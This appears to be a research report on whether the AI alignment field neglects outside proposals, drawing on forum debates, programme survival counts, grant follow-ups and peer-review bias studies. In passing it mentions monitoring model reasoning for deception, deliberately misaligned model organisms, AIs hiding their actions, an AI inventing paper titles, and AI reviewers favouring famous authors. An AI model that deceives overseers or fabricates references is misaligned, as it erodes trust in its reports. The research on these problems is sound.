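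When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen replied at length that sharing it would not help until people understood the argument's premises and overall shape. In his experience, people usually could not follow the argument if they spent less than a fifth as much time on it as he spent explaining it to them. He complained that a well-known researcher had dismissed it after some light reading. This may explain why the argument got fewer careful readers than its subject deserved, but the argument is still missing a step.

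#### What critics replied

Several people did engage with the argument's substance. One thought it might hold over infinite time but would matter only if the failure came soon enough. The same person suspected that it assumed an incompetent superintelligence that neglected to monitor its own parts. Petillo answered that the argument didn't assume infinite time and that extra monitoring would not help if the task was impossible. Another reader pointed out that people already run some systems with very low failure rates, so small errors need not build up.

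In the comments on *The Control Problem*, a critic argued that Ellen had shown at most that the problem was unsolvable in practice, not that it was logically impossible to solve. The critic said that people resist dangerous incentives, sometimes for generations, and that a superhuman AI might do so reliably enough that a failure would never be expected. They cited India's protection of cattle as an example of a more intelligent species restraining itself. Ellen replied that self-sufficient machines are different from the cases in such comparisons because they would not depend on people at all, whereas even a child who ignores adults still depends on them.

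Leake, who was trying to build an aligned superintelligence, rejected the argument on the grounds that such an AI would notice the danger of harmful selection among its own parts and choose a policy that prevented it. This is a good reply if the AI has enough control to carry out the policy. Landry denies that it would, so the disagreement is still about the fifth step of the argument.

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, was more sceptical of the work as a whole. He criticised Ellen's programme in January 2024 in the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, and the two then argued about Landry. Kwa objected to calling an informal argument a "proof". He thought a reader might have to work through Landry's 517-page book on metaphysics to assess it properly. He pointed out that errors in semiconductor factories don't accumulate until they kill everyone inside, because people and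 automated systems correct them. Ellen answered that factories have to remain safe enough for the people who run them, and that this pressure would disappear once machines could run everything.

Ellen also said that he had never claimed a mathematical proof, and that he and Landry now preferred the term "formal reasoning". Paul Christiano had once written that scientists would probably regard one of Landry's essays as "crankery". Ellen thought this judgement was hasty and based on a misreading, while Kwa thought it was reasonable for someone without time to study the book. Christiano's remark is a dismissal in the sense above. It does not refute any particular premise, though it may have been a sensible way to decide what to read.

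#### Turning it into mathematics

The most serious attempt to make the argument checkable involved Anders Sandberg, a researcher then at Oxford. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* reports that explaining one model to him took eight hours of conversation. The project's description lists five conversations and invites volunteers to help construct a mathematical proof.

The model is named after hash functions, which scramble data so thoroughly that changing one letter of the input changes the whole output. Some sequences of actions by a general AI would eventually kill everyone. If these are mixed in with the rest like the outputs of a hash function, a control system simpler than the AI has no quick way to tell which are deadly. But if the deadly sequences lie mostly together, the system can avoid that whole region.

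A theorem about the thoroughly mixed case would be a real result, but someone would also have to show that the physical world is thoroughly mixed. Kwa expected the project to produce a result like Rice's theorem, with premises too strong for anyone to learn much from it about actual AI systems.

Landry's argument received objections from at least five people, which is more direct criticism than many published papers get. None of them proved that lasting control is possible, so the argument is unproven rather than refuted, but the burden of proof is on the person who claims impossibility. The critic who raised the example of India's cattle thought the argument's ecological perspective was valuable even without the claim of logical necessity, because the physical needs of machines might shape the distant future more than their initial goals do. Ellen has not adopted that weaker version. In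 mid-2026, his profile on the funding site Manifund still described his technical research as clarifying why the control problem would be unsolvable.

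## How many individual research programmes are still active years later?

Hibbard, Armstrong, Leake and Landry are on record because other people argued with them, so they are a poor sample of individual research. A survey of current work is a better sample because its compilers choose the entries before anyone knows how the work will turn out. Of 12 programmes that depended on one or two people in 2023, four were clearly still active two years later and two had become part of other work. It is unclear what happened to the other six.

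### Twelve programmes from 2023

The 12 programmes come from the first edition of an annual review of technical AI safety. Its compilers included any programme they had heard of that at least one person had recently been working on. The sample is the entries that name one or two people and that the review doesn't present as the work of a company, institute or research group. Two later editions help to trace the programmes: *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a project of the firm Arb Research.

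Each programme falls into one of four classes:

- Active: the 2025 edition has a separate entry for it, with new papers or posts.
- Absorbed: a later edition describes the work as part of a larger programme, or as having turned into something else.
- Abandoned: the 2024 edition's "graveyard" of inactive work includes it.
- Unknown: none of these applies.

| Programme and people named in 2023 | Aim | Later record | Class |
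|---|---|---|---|
| Causal abstractions (Erik Jenner, Atticus Geiger) | Describe a model's algorithm without the irrelevant detail | Listed in both years, 3 outputs in 2025 | Active |
| Social-instinct AGI (Steve Byrnes) | Learn how the brain produces moral instincts and adapt them for AI | Listed in both years, 6 outputs in 2025 | Active |
| Learning-theoretic programme (Vanessa Kosoy) | Build a mathematical theory of aligned agents | Listed in both years, 6 outputs in 2025 | Active |
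| Natural abstractions (John Wentworth) | Test whether different minds learn similar concepts | Listed in both years, 10 outputs in 2025 | Active |
| Provably safe systems (Steve Omohundro, Max Tegmark) | Allow only actions that come with a safety proof | Part of guaranteed safe AI from 2024 | Absorbed |
| Shard theory (Quintin Pope, Alex Turner) | Explain an agent's goals as many separate influences | "Descendants" listed in 2024 | Absorbed |
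| Cyborgism (Janus, Kees Dupuis) | Train people to do research together with language models | Listed in 2024 only | Unknown |
| QACI (Tamsin Leake) | Define an AI's goal by what a person would answer | Listed in 2024 only | Unknown |
| Concept extrapolation (Stuart Armstrong) | Extend learned concepts safely to new situations | No entry | Unknown |
| Algorithm interpretability (Victor Levoso) | Find out whether certain models learn by trial and error while running | No entry | Unknown |
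| Disempowerment formalism (Damiano Fornasiere, Pietro Greiner) | Define loss of power mathematically | No entry | Unknown |
| Performative prediction (Rubi Hudson) | Remove an AI's incentive to make its own forecasts come true | No entry | Unknown |

None of the 12 programmes counts as abandoned, but researchers seldom announce that they have given up, and some of the six programmes whose status is unknown have probably ended. Between 4 and 10 of the 12 could still be active in their own right. The split is similar among the seven programmes that the first edition estimated had the equivalent of two full-time people or fewer, of which three are active, one was absorbed and three are unknown.

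Some of the unknown programmes may have continued unnoticed. The compilers spent only about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025. They left Byrnes out of the 2024 edition at first, then restored his programme after he commented that he was still working on it. They also missed Armstrong, who published a fuller account of his algorithm with several colleagues in 2025. Counting that paper would raise the number of active programmes to five. Arb Research also grouped the 2025 entries more by type of solution than by leader, so a programme with no heading may only have been relabelled.

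The output counts are also approximate. Someone who works on a programme listed in the 2025 edition pointed out that all three outputs listed for it had the right links but titles that an AI model seemed to have invented.

The survival rate doesn't apply to a newly announced proposal, because all 12 programmes had already lasted long enough for the compilers to hear of them. Holtman's corrigibility work, for example, received only a passing mention in 2023 as a "neglected result". The rate may also be much lower over longer periods. One of the editors wrote in 2023 that the active programmes had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field, though he didn't count them.

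### Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme

Vanessa Kosoy's programme is one of the few that lasted. It won an AI Alignment Prize award in 2018 and was still producing results in 2025. Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems and defines what it means for one to be aligned with the other. The theory should yield conditions that a training method must meet to produce an aligned agent.

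The programme's standard of proof comes from learning theory, where a typical theorem sets an upper limit on an agent's regret. Regret is what the agent loses by having to learn, measured as the difference between the reward it could have secured if it had known the relevant facts from the start and the reward it actually got. Suppose an agent's regret after *n* decisions is at most 2√*n* points. After 100 decisions it has lost at most 20 points, or 0.2 per decision. After 10,000 it has lost at most 200, or 0.02 per decision, so it does almost as well as an agent that knew the relevant facts from the start.

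Theorems of this kind usually assume that the agent can recover from any mistake it makes while learning, but a powerful AI might do something irreversible. In 2019 Kosoy proved a limit on regret for an agent that can sometimes hand a decision to an adviser who knows how to avoid such mistakes. The proof covers only small, idealised worlds with finite numbers of situations, actions and theories for the agent to consider.

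A second difficulty is that the world is far more complicated than any agent in it, so none of the agent's theories will be exactly right. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with a researcher who writes as Diffractor, lets the agent work with ranges of probabilities. Suppose one slot machine gives a point 40 per cent of the time, and another gives a point between 30 and 60 per cent of the time, varying in ways the agent can't predict. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases and prefers the first machine, which guarantees an average of 0.4 points per play instead of 0.3. In 2024 Kosoy proved a limit on regret for a class of problems like this one, in which the agent must learn the ranges from experience.

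These results are partial, and none shows that a system as complex as a language model would learn or pursue what people value. The other 2024 results in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* concern bargaining between agents, the running time of simple machines, and quantum mechanics. All of this may be necessary groundwork, but it is still far from a training method.

The programme remains small. The 2024 edition estimated that three people worked on it full time, and Arb Research named Kosoy, Diffractor and Gergely Szücs in 2025. The 2026 experiment with infra-Bayesian agents in Newcomb's problem drew on the theory. The 2023 and 2024 editions list only one critic, Dávid Matolcsi, who by 2024 was working on ARC's theoretical programme.

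### Grantees two years later

An earlier follow-up, Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), looked up people who had received grants in two rounds from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund concerned with humanity's long-term future. In the second round, the fund gave 21 grantees a total of $875,150 (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019).

Every grantee had at least two years to produce something before the follow-up. Sempere searched briefly for each one on Google, LessWrong and a related forum, then judged the outcome against what the fund could have expected. He mostly worked alone and left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest.

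| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected. These 11 received about 41 per cent of the money. Excluding the six grants with very little information raises the success rate to 65 per cent. Sempere himself gave a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, which he found intuitively disappointing, but he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

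When he followed up some of the cases that lacked public information, he learned that several people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He had at first been inclined to treat the lack of information as a sign of failure. Some unknown programmes in the 2023 sample have probably produced such work too. He also noticed that grantees with previous experience of the kind of work they proposed did significantly better.

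The results provide little evidence about alignment proposals. To avoid embarrassing people over speculative judgements, Sempere published only two individual ratings, and neither is for a proposal. One is for a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about alignment. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, while noting that nobody knew whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor. The other is for a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser said the money kept it going until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved its events online. A researcher could likewise earn a good rating by publishing several papers on a method that doesn't work.

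### Why survival is weak evidence

A programme needs money and people to survive, and both can come or go for reasons unrelated to whether the idea is right. The programmes of Levoso, Hudson, and Fornasiere and Greiner each had between about $33,000 and $86,000 in 2023, and none of the three appears in either later edition. That would pay one person for perhaps a year, so the work may have stopped because the money ran out. Kosoy received money indirectly from the UK agency ARIA for work on guaranteed safe AI, a neighbouring programme. That support helped her to continue, but it doesn't show whether the learning-theoretic theory is right.

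A research programme is more likely to survive losing its founder if an institution can replace them. Christiano was one of two people named for ARC's theoretical programme in 2023. By 2024 he had moved to the US government's AI Safety Institute, but the 2024 edition named six other people at ARC, and the work had five outputs the following year. Leake's QACI had less institutional support, so it could end if Leake stopped, even if nobody had found a fatal flaw.

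Research on an idea can also continue after the group that developed it stops. The 2024 graveyard includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they choose. The 2025 edition listed ten new outputs on the subject, mostly from other researchers working on the same questions.

A change in the technology can also revive an idea. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and Ansh Radhakrishnan led a programme at Anthropic to make models write out their reasoning in plain language, so that people could check it for signs of deception. The review's 2024 edition listed it among programmes with no public output that year. But in September 2024 companies began releasing "reasoning" models, which write at length before they answer, and this gave researchers much more to check. By the end of 2025, the review had 17 outputs on monitoring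 such reasoning.

The problem of teaching human values to machines changed even more. According to Transformer, Bengio, Russell and Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, were still debating in 2019 whether AI would ever understand human values. At the time, leading systems learned by trial and error in simulated environments. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nobody knew how to teach such a system what people care about. Language models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, and in doing so they pick up a good deal about human values.

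Hibbard's confidence that machines could learn human values looks more justified now than it did in 2001. But the error he admitted in 2012 is still an error, because knowing what people value doesn't give an AI a reason to respect those values.

### How much of alignment is solved?

Some researchers now think the problem has changed so much that further speculative work is unnecessary. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, told Transformer that he quit his AI safety job in December because there was "no point" in doing more of it. He argues that models already understand human values fairly well from training on human text, and that developers can fail at alignment many times and still recover. The second argument depends on no single new model suddenly gaining a decisive advantage. He thinks this is a safe assumption because new models need enormous investment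 and improve fairly slowly during training, and progress between models has so far been very smooth. Dalrymple's lower estimate of extinction risk reflects similar optimism about current models.

Researchers have also become better at learning from failure. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods, values "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately misalign to study the fault and test remedies. Soares and colleagues lacked this advantage in 2015, when they could test a shutdown proposal only on paper.

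Hubinger nevertheless agrees with Leike and Greenblatt that the crucial difficulty is overseeing systems more capable than people, which nobody has yet had to do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks trouble is most likely when systems become more capable than people, because they will have many more ways to act, including hiding what they do. He has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

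The benefits of human text may also not last, because developers have been adding more trial-and-error training on top of it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* warned that language models could lose their present safety properties as a result. In a note to the same edition, Kosoy doubted that models trained only on human text would transform the world. She thought that if they did, it would be because they were implicitly doing something like trial-and-error learning.

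Others distinguish between whether people can solve the problem and whether they will. Russell believes that safe AI is possible, but that companies won't make their systems safe enough without regulation. He thinks the systems would have to be millions of times safer to reach the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt thinks that international coordination and heavy investment could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent.

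The optimists have a strong case on current models, which turned out easier to align than many people expected. Their claim that developers can keep recovering from mistakes is less secure, because it extrapolates from mistakes that people were able to notice. The Hugging Face attack that Großmann describes is evidence for both sides, because current methods didn't prevent it but people found out and could respond.

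The 2024 edition covered eight of the 12 programmes in the 2023 sample and recorded how difficult each assumed alignment would be. Five were meant for the harder situation, at or near the worst case, in which AI systems commonly seek power and can deceive people without practice. Two assumed something less severe, and only shard theory's successors took the optimistic view. The edition estimated that more than 1,000 people were working full time on the optimistic approach of correcting models as faults appear, compared with three on Kosoy's programme and one on Byrnes's. Much of the individual work may never be needed if Garriga-Alonso is right. But if Leike and Hubinger are right, the work hasn't yet faced the problems that will really test it, and a programme's survival from 2023 to 2025 is very little evidence of whether it will succeed.

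## What separated the proposals that gained traction from those that were ignored?

Other people have put years of work into Wei Dai's decision rule and Paul Christiano's training scheme, while Koen Holtman's safety layer and Tamsin Leake's QACI drew mostly forum replies. The first two ideas may have been better, or researchers may have listened more readily to people they already knew. These cases give some clues, but experiments on peer review in other fields are better evidence of how much an author's name matters.

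### Twelve cases compared

In the table below, a proposal gained traction if people outside the author's own team extended, tested or used it. Prizes, citations and forum replies don't count. The other columns describe the proposal when its author first published it:

- Precise: a reader could check a proof or describe a case in which the proposal fails.
- Objections: the author dealt with known objections or named the proposal's weak points.
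- Modest: the author claimed neither a full solution nor a proof that none exists.
- Usable: the author published enough for others to run the method or prove something about it.
- Known: the author was already in regular contact with people who studied the problem.
- Funded: an organisation was paying for the work.

A question mark after an answer means it is doubtful, and a question mark alone means the answer is unclear.

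| Proposal | Traction | Precise | Objections | Modest | Usable | Known | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, utility indifference (2010) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dai, updateless decision theory (2009) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No |
| Christiano, amplification (from 2014) | Yes | No? | Yes? | Yes | No | Yes? | No? |
| Dalrymple, open agency architecture (2022) | Yes | No? | Yes? | Yes? | No | Yes | Yes? |
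| Kosoy, learning-theoretic programme (2018) | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes? |
| Thornley, preferential gaps (2023) | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes? |
| Snyder, conflict theorem (2023) | No | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| Holtman, safety layer (2019) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No? | No |
| Hibbard, machines that value happiness (2001) | No | Yes | No | No? | No | No? | ? |
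| Armstrong, concept extrapolation (2023) | No | Yes? | Yes? | No? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leake, QACI (2023) | No | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | No? | Yes? | Yes |
| Landry, impossibility argument | No? | No | ? | No | No | No? | ? |

The proposals that gained traction differed most from those that were ignored in being modest and coming from people known in the field. All six that gained traction had both traits. Of the six that were ignored, two were modest and two came from people known in the field. Precision did not separate the groups, since four of the successful proposals and five of the ignored ones were precise.

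Twelve cases are too few to establish much. If modesty made no difference, a split as uneven as six to two would still happen about 6 per cent of the time, and checking six factors makes it more likely that at least one will show such a split by chance. Treating David Dalrymple's very ambitious plan as immodest would raise the 6 per cent figure to 24 per cent. Anyone who codes these cases also knows how they turned out, and so can easily remember a successful author as modest. The table leaves out proposals that got no response at all, so it can't show how often a modest proposal by an unknown author succeeds.

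### Testing each factor

Precise proposals seem to get a verdict sooner, whether good or bad. Stuart Armstrong's formula for utility indifference was exact enough for MIRI's researchers to find where it failed and work on repairs. Bill Hibbard's proposal was also clear enough to attack, but the attack succeeded and nobody else developed the idea. Dalrymple's architecture was harder to refute because so much of it had yet to be built, and it received £59 million.

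Answering known objections doesn't guarantee an audience. Elliott Thornley listed the weaknesses of preferential gaps, and later papers discussed the idea. Holtman responded in detail to the failures found in 2015 but still got little follow-up work, perhaps because Holtman also claimed to have met every condition, and readers of such a claim may look for one exception and stop there. But Maximilian Snyder made a modest claim and proved it, and the theorem seems to have had little effect apart from winning a prize.

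Armstrong appears twice in the table, which helps to separate the effect of a proposal's features from that of its author's. He was well known in the field by 2023, and a company was paying for his work on concept extrapolation. But the first paper on it didn't explain the algorithm well enough for outsiders to rebuild it, while anyone could work with his 2010 formula. An organisation also supported Leake, while Dai had no funding, so initial funding seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a proposal to gain traction.

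### Causes and effects

Some apparent reasons for a proposal's success are partly results of that success. Dalrymple got his government budget and Christiano got his job at OpenAI after publishing their ideas, and these positions then funded much of the later work. Proposals also become more precise as people work on them. MIRI's researchers restated Dai's theory for an academic audience, and others could run Christiano's scheme only after several years of development.

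Publishing enough detail for others to use the method is the most plausible cause of traction, because outsiders can't extend a method they can't reproduce. Modest claims and contacts in the field are harder to interpret because both may come from experience. Someone who has worked on the shutdown problem for years has met the people who raise the usual objections and is less likely to announce a full solution. That person's proposals are probably better too. Experience could therefore explain the whole pattern in the table, even if readers ignored tone and reputation.

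### The case for a quality filter

One explanation is that the field ignores most proposals because they repeat known failures. The ELK contest supports this, since a few counterexamples defeated most entries. On this view, reputation is a reasonable shortcut. One LessWrong reader argued that anyone able to make a major contribution to alignment could probably first make a smaller one that would be easier to check.

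The reader was answering a user called MadHatter, who posted a serious alignment proposal in November 2023 and jokingly titled it as an agenda that "they" didn't want people to know about. MadHatter developed the proposal in a series called *The Ethicophysics*, which sets out to solve the alignment problem "rather than discussing it ad infinitum". In *Ethicophysics for Skeptics*, MadHatter describes the theory as a set of algorithms that suggest decisions in moral situations involving several learning agents.

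The post predicted that any solution to alignment would be very unpopular on LessWrong at first. MadHatter added that the work would stay unpopular until somebody of high status endorsed it. But a wrong theory would be unpopular too, so unpopularity doesn't show whether the work is wrong or only lacks an endorsement.

MadHatter also offered $1,000 for the most helpful explanation of why the posts were doing badly, and $100 each for three more. Readers complained that there had been five posts in five hours, that one paper was behind several links and a login page, and that the paper made enormous claims about religion and history without mentioning earlier work. Readers also raised technical objections. When a related post proposed controlling GPT-4 with three new tokens (the units of text a model reads), one reader pointed out that the tokens would mean nothing to the model.

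Most of these complaints concern presentation, and a correct theory could have the same faults. However, readers can't check an argument they can't find, and MadHatter paid all four bounties. Another reply warned that readers quickly give up on unfamiliar authors because they have seen hundreds of bad posts for every surprisingly good one. MadHatter had a doctorate in computer science and had led a machine-learning team, so readers evidently wanted a record of work in alignment itself.

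The quality explanation also assumes that people can find out which ideas have already failed. According to the 2023 survey *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the field has "nearly no ratchet" and no common knowledge of what people have abandoned or why. Newcomers may therefore repeat old mistakes that nobody has recorded in an obvious place.

### The case for a membership filter

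The other explanation is that the field favours its own members and people who share their assumptions. *Prestige over merit* (2025), a study of AI reviewers, distinguishes hierarchical bias, which favours people of higher status, from homophilic bias, which favours people who resemble the reviewer. Someone with high status outside the field could still be disadvantaged by homophilic bias.

#### The judges of AI Alignment Awards

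Critics said the panel for AI Alignment Awards was too narrow. By one commenter's count, the four senior judges first announced had only one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference between them. He respected the judges but thought more than 60 per cent of the people in his laboratory would react badly to the prize, for example by concluding that alignment's supporters knew nothing about machine learning. Sam Bowman, a researcher helping with another contest, agreed that the large prizes, subjective criteria and insular panel would look "pretty fishy to established researchers". But he expected the judging to be fair, so his complaint was mainly about the field's reputation.

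Holtman's criticism was about shared assumptions. He associated two of the judges, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, with the view that alignment requires a scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat less radical proposals. He volunteered to join the panel. He also complained that people on alignment forums argued about informal ideas while ignoring papers with proofs.

The organisers replied that they had chosen judges for their knowledge of the two contest problems. Lauro Langosco had led the first paper on goal misgeneralization, and Soares had led the 2015 corrigibility paper. The contest was not mainly for established machine-learning researchers, and the organisers said those they consulted beforehand had not found it extremely weird. They invited Holtman to email them about judging, but he was not among the judges they later named.

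The results give Holtman's fear little support. The judges gave one prize to a team that used ordinary language models to write tests, which is not revolutionary science, and another to Thornley for a way of training agents. This is weak evidence, because nobody published the losing entries, which may include a less radical proposal.

Some people also engaged with Holtman's work. When he said that corrigibility was mostly solved, another commenter asked for the papers, and Holtman supplied a long annotated list. One reader started with the 2019 paper and thought it solved a toy version of the problem, which would still be "a big deal" if the result held. Holtman replied that this was not the paper to read first. An outsider's work is easier to overlook if even an interested reader starts with the wrong paper.

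#### Membership of the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum has more formal limits on who can post. In 2021, its *Welcome & FAQ!* put the membership at about 50 to 100 people, who can post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Working professionally on alignment isn't enough to qualify. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator says people usually get in by writing good comments that get promoted, doing alignment work that the moderator recognises and thinks is good, or attending certain events. The last two routes favour people with contacts.

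The researcher Peter Hase challenged this arrangement in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021). He said he had applied three times and reached the moderators only through a personal connection. The forum carried a long review he had co-written of research on interpreting AI models, but he couldn't answer comments on it because he wasn't a member. Hase warned that a system so dependent on trust might look like "an old boys' club". He said it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there.

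A moderator apologised and said the problem with comments was a software bug. He explained that members act more like a journal's editors than its authors, and that the application form was only meant to collect information for later rounds of invitations. Before the forum opened, nearly all the researchers the team consulted had said they wouldn't take part in an open forum. Outsiders could still post on LessWrong, where members would see their work. The team had also decided against trial memberships because it expected people to feel angry or disappointed if their trials ended without an invitation.

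The moderator told Hase that the team had considered him and decided he did not yet meet the standard. But the moderator conceded that the team might have a blind spot about Hase's subject, because much of that research appeared in computer science journals, which they hadn't followed closely. This is what the membership explanation predicts, since the moderators didn't seem to dislike the work but knew less about it because it came from outside their usual circle.

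Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit posts directly to the forum and should get a decision within three days. If a post is rejected, its author should receive at least one sentence of explanation, and the post still appears on LessWrong. This addresses part of Hase's complaint, though the forum openly accepts that it will miss some good material to keep its average quality high. In *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, another user complains of contacting a moderator, emailing the team when the conversation stalled, and then posting in an open thread. This is only the user's account, and it doesn't show whether their work was good.

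#### People who don't post

Some people may keep their ideas to themselves. In 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect disaster from AI. A mathematics graduate student wrote down several disagreements but kept them private until Christiano published a similar list. The student held back mainly because of the effort of turning notes into a proper post, and secondarily for fear that readers would dismiss an unknown writer's post as the ramblings of a self-impressed newcomer. Yudkowsky answered that people who disagreed with him should say so, especially if they thought they had solutions. Others replied that his dismissive tone discouraged them.

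A commenter on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* made a related complaint that some of the field's first thinkers had called everyone else fakers. The commenter regularly had to tell anxious newcomers that they didn't need to master decision theory. If such anxiety is common, some people never submit a proposal, so counts of rejected proposals underestimate the effect of membership in the field.

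### Experiments on authors' names

The best way to separate quality from reputation is to show reviewers the same work under different names. *Nobel and novice* (Huber et al., 2022) did this with an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some neither.

| Name shown | Agreed to review | Recommended rejection |
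|---|---|---|
| Smith | 38.5% | 23% |
| None | 30.7% | 48% |
| Inoua | 28.5% | 65% |

The middle column comes from *Pandora's Box*, a journal piece that describes the experiment. The researchers contacted 3,300 people, of whom 821 agreed to review the paper. To make the verdicts comparable, they took reviewers who had accepted an invitation with no author's name on it and randomly assigned each of them one of the three versions. The invitation figures suggest that a famous name also makes people more willing to read the work, which matters for ignored proposals. But the experiment used a single paper, and few authors are as famous as a Nobel laureate.

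Results elsewhere are mixed. *The present and future of peer review* describes an experiment at a computing conference in which reviewers who could see authors' names were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. But *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have questioned that experiment's design. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found only weak signs of bias when people assessed abstracts. Good experiments are rare because researchers can't freely interfere with real decisions. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that existing studies can reach incompatible conclusions.

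Personal ties may matter as well as fame. *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* cites a Swedish study in which success rates for medical grants were about 15 per cent higher when the applicant had a personal connection with a committee member. The applicants with connections may also have been better, so favouritism may not explain the whole difference.

#### Evidence from machine learning

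Two studies of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, are closer to alignment. Reviewers there don't see authors' names, but many papers are posted online before review starts, so a reviewer can find out who wrote them. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) split the 2026 submissions by whether their authors were easy to identify. They sorted institutions into ten tiers and compared ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

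When authors were hidden, papers from top-tier institutions scored about 0.45 points higher than those from the bottom tier, based on the average tier of each paper's authors. When authors were identifiable, the gap was about 0.64 points. The extra 0.19 points is a rough estimate of the effect of a visible reputation, but counting only the first author's institution reduces it to 0.06, which could easily be chance. About 70 per cent of the 0.64-point gap was present even when reviewers couldn't easily identify the authors, which suggests that quality explains most of it. But reviewers can sometimes guess who wrote a paper, and authors who post early may differ from those who don't.

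Zhao and colleagues also asked five AI models to review 600 of the papers, changing only the description of the author. With four of the models, describing the author as famous rather than little known raised the rating by 0.2 to 0.6 points. People who ask a chatbot to assess an alignment proposal can reduce this bias by leaving out who wrote it.

The other study, *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026), analysed 10,416 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 whose review scores didn't settle the decision. At equal scores, the acceptance rate was 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower for papers without an author from a top-25 institution. The gap was 3.4 points when an early online version revealed who wrote the paper, and 0.2 points for papers without an early version.

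Ibrahim and colleagues then tested whether outsiders had to meet a higher standard. If they did, outsiders' papers, both accepted and rejected, should later do better than other papers with the same scores and the same decision. The team compared citations, measures of originality and, for rejected papers, where they eventually appeared. None of the 27 tests gave reliable evidence of a higher standard. The conference officials who made the final decisions may have used institutions as a fairly accurate guide to quality, which anonymous review is supposed to prevent. This would combine the two explanations, and it would still be unfair to a good paper from an obscure institution.

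The evidence that reviewers reject unconventional ideas is weaker. *Is novel research worth doing?* examined peer review at 49 journals and found that reviewers' recommendations were not strongly associated with novelty or conventionality. However, Holtman worried about judges who prefer one theory of what alignment requires, a preference that a general measure of novelty wouldn't detect.

#### A test for alignment proposals

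Forum readers usually see the author's name and can skip any post, so reputation could matter more on LessWrong than at ICLR. An experiment like the one with Smith and Inoua could test this. With a well-known researcher's consent, the organisers could show one unpublished proposal under that person's name, an unknown name or no name, and ask readers whether it needs a new counterexample.

The organisers would need about 18 readers per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as wide as 23 against 65 per cent. They would need about 130 per version to have the same chance of detecting the narrower gap between no name and an unknown name, 48 against 65 per cent. A test on the whole Alignment Forum, which had 50 to 100 members in 2021, could have detected a very large bias but probably not a moderate one. The organisers would also have to repeat the test with several proposals,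 because reputation may matter less when a proof is easy to check.

A planned journal could collect some of this evidence as part of its normal work. Riedel and MacKinlay (2026), in *An Alignment Journal*, argue that peer review in alignment is fragmented and that attention on forums can follow trends and hype. They want the journal to pay reviewers and publish figures on its performance, and admit that it could become a "status-chasing bottleneck". If authors agreed, the editors could show their names to randomly chosen reviewers and compare those reviewers' recommendations with the others'.

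## How likely is a new claim to be right?

How much time to give a proposal by an unfamiliar author depends partly on how often such claims are right. The contests suggest that fewer than about 1 in 100 entries are full solutions, but they drew too few entries to distinguish a rate of 1 in 200 from 1 in 20,000. Other evidence comes from mathematicians, who have been receiving claimed solutions to famous problems for much longer, and from companies that offer prizes for technical solutions and know how many of their problems outsiders solve.

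### Two famous problems in mathematics

Some problems have answers that are easy to check but seem hard to find. For example, anyone can check that a round trip on a road map visits every town exactly once, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds such a trip on every large map. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a correct solution.

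The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a list, *The P-versus-NP page*, of attempts to settle whether P equals NP. When he last revised it, in September 2016, it had 116 numbered entries covering about 30 years. Dozens conclude that P equals NP and dozens conclude that it doesn't, so dozens must be wrong whatever the answer is. Woeginger wrote that experts had thoroughly checked and accepted only one of the papers, and that paper doesn't settle the question.

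No successes in 116 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.5 per cent, by the same calculation as for the contests. The count is rough because several authors appear more than once, a few entries don't claim to settle the question, and one reads like a joke. Publication didn't guarantee quality. One paper appeared in a journal that required two positive reviews, and another won a certificate of merit from a conference.

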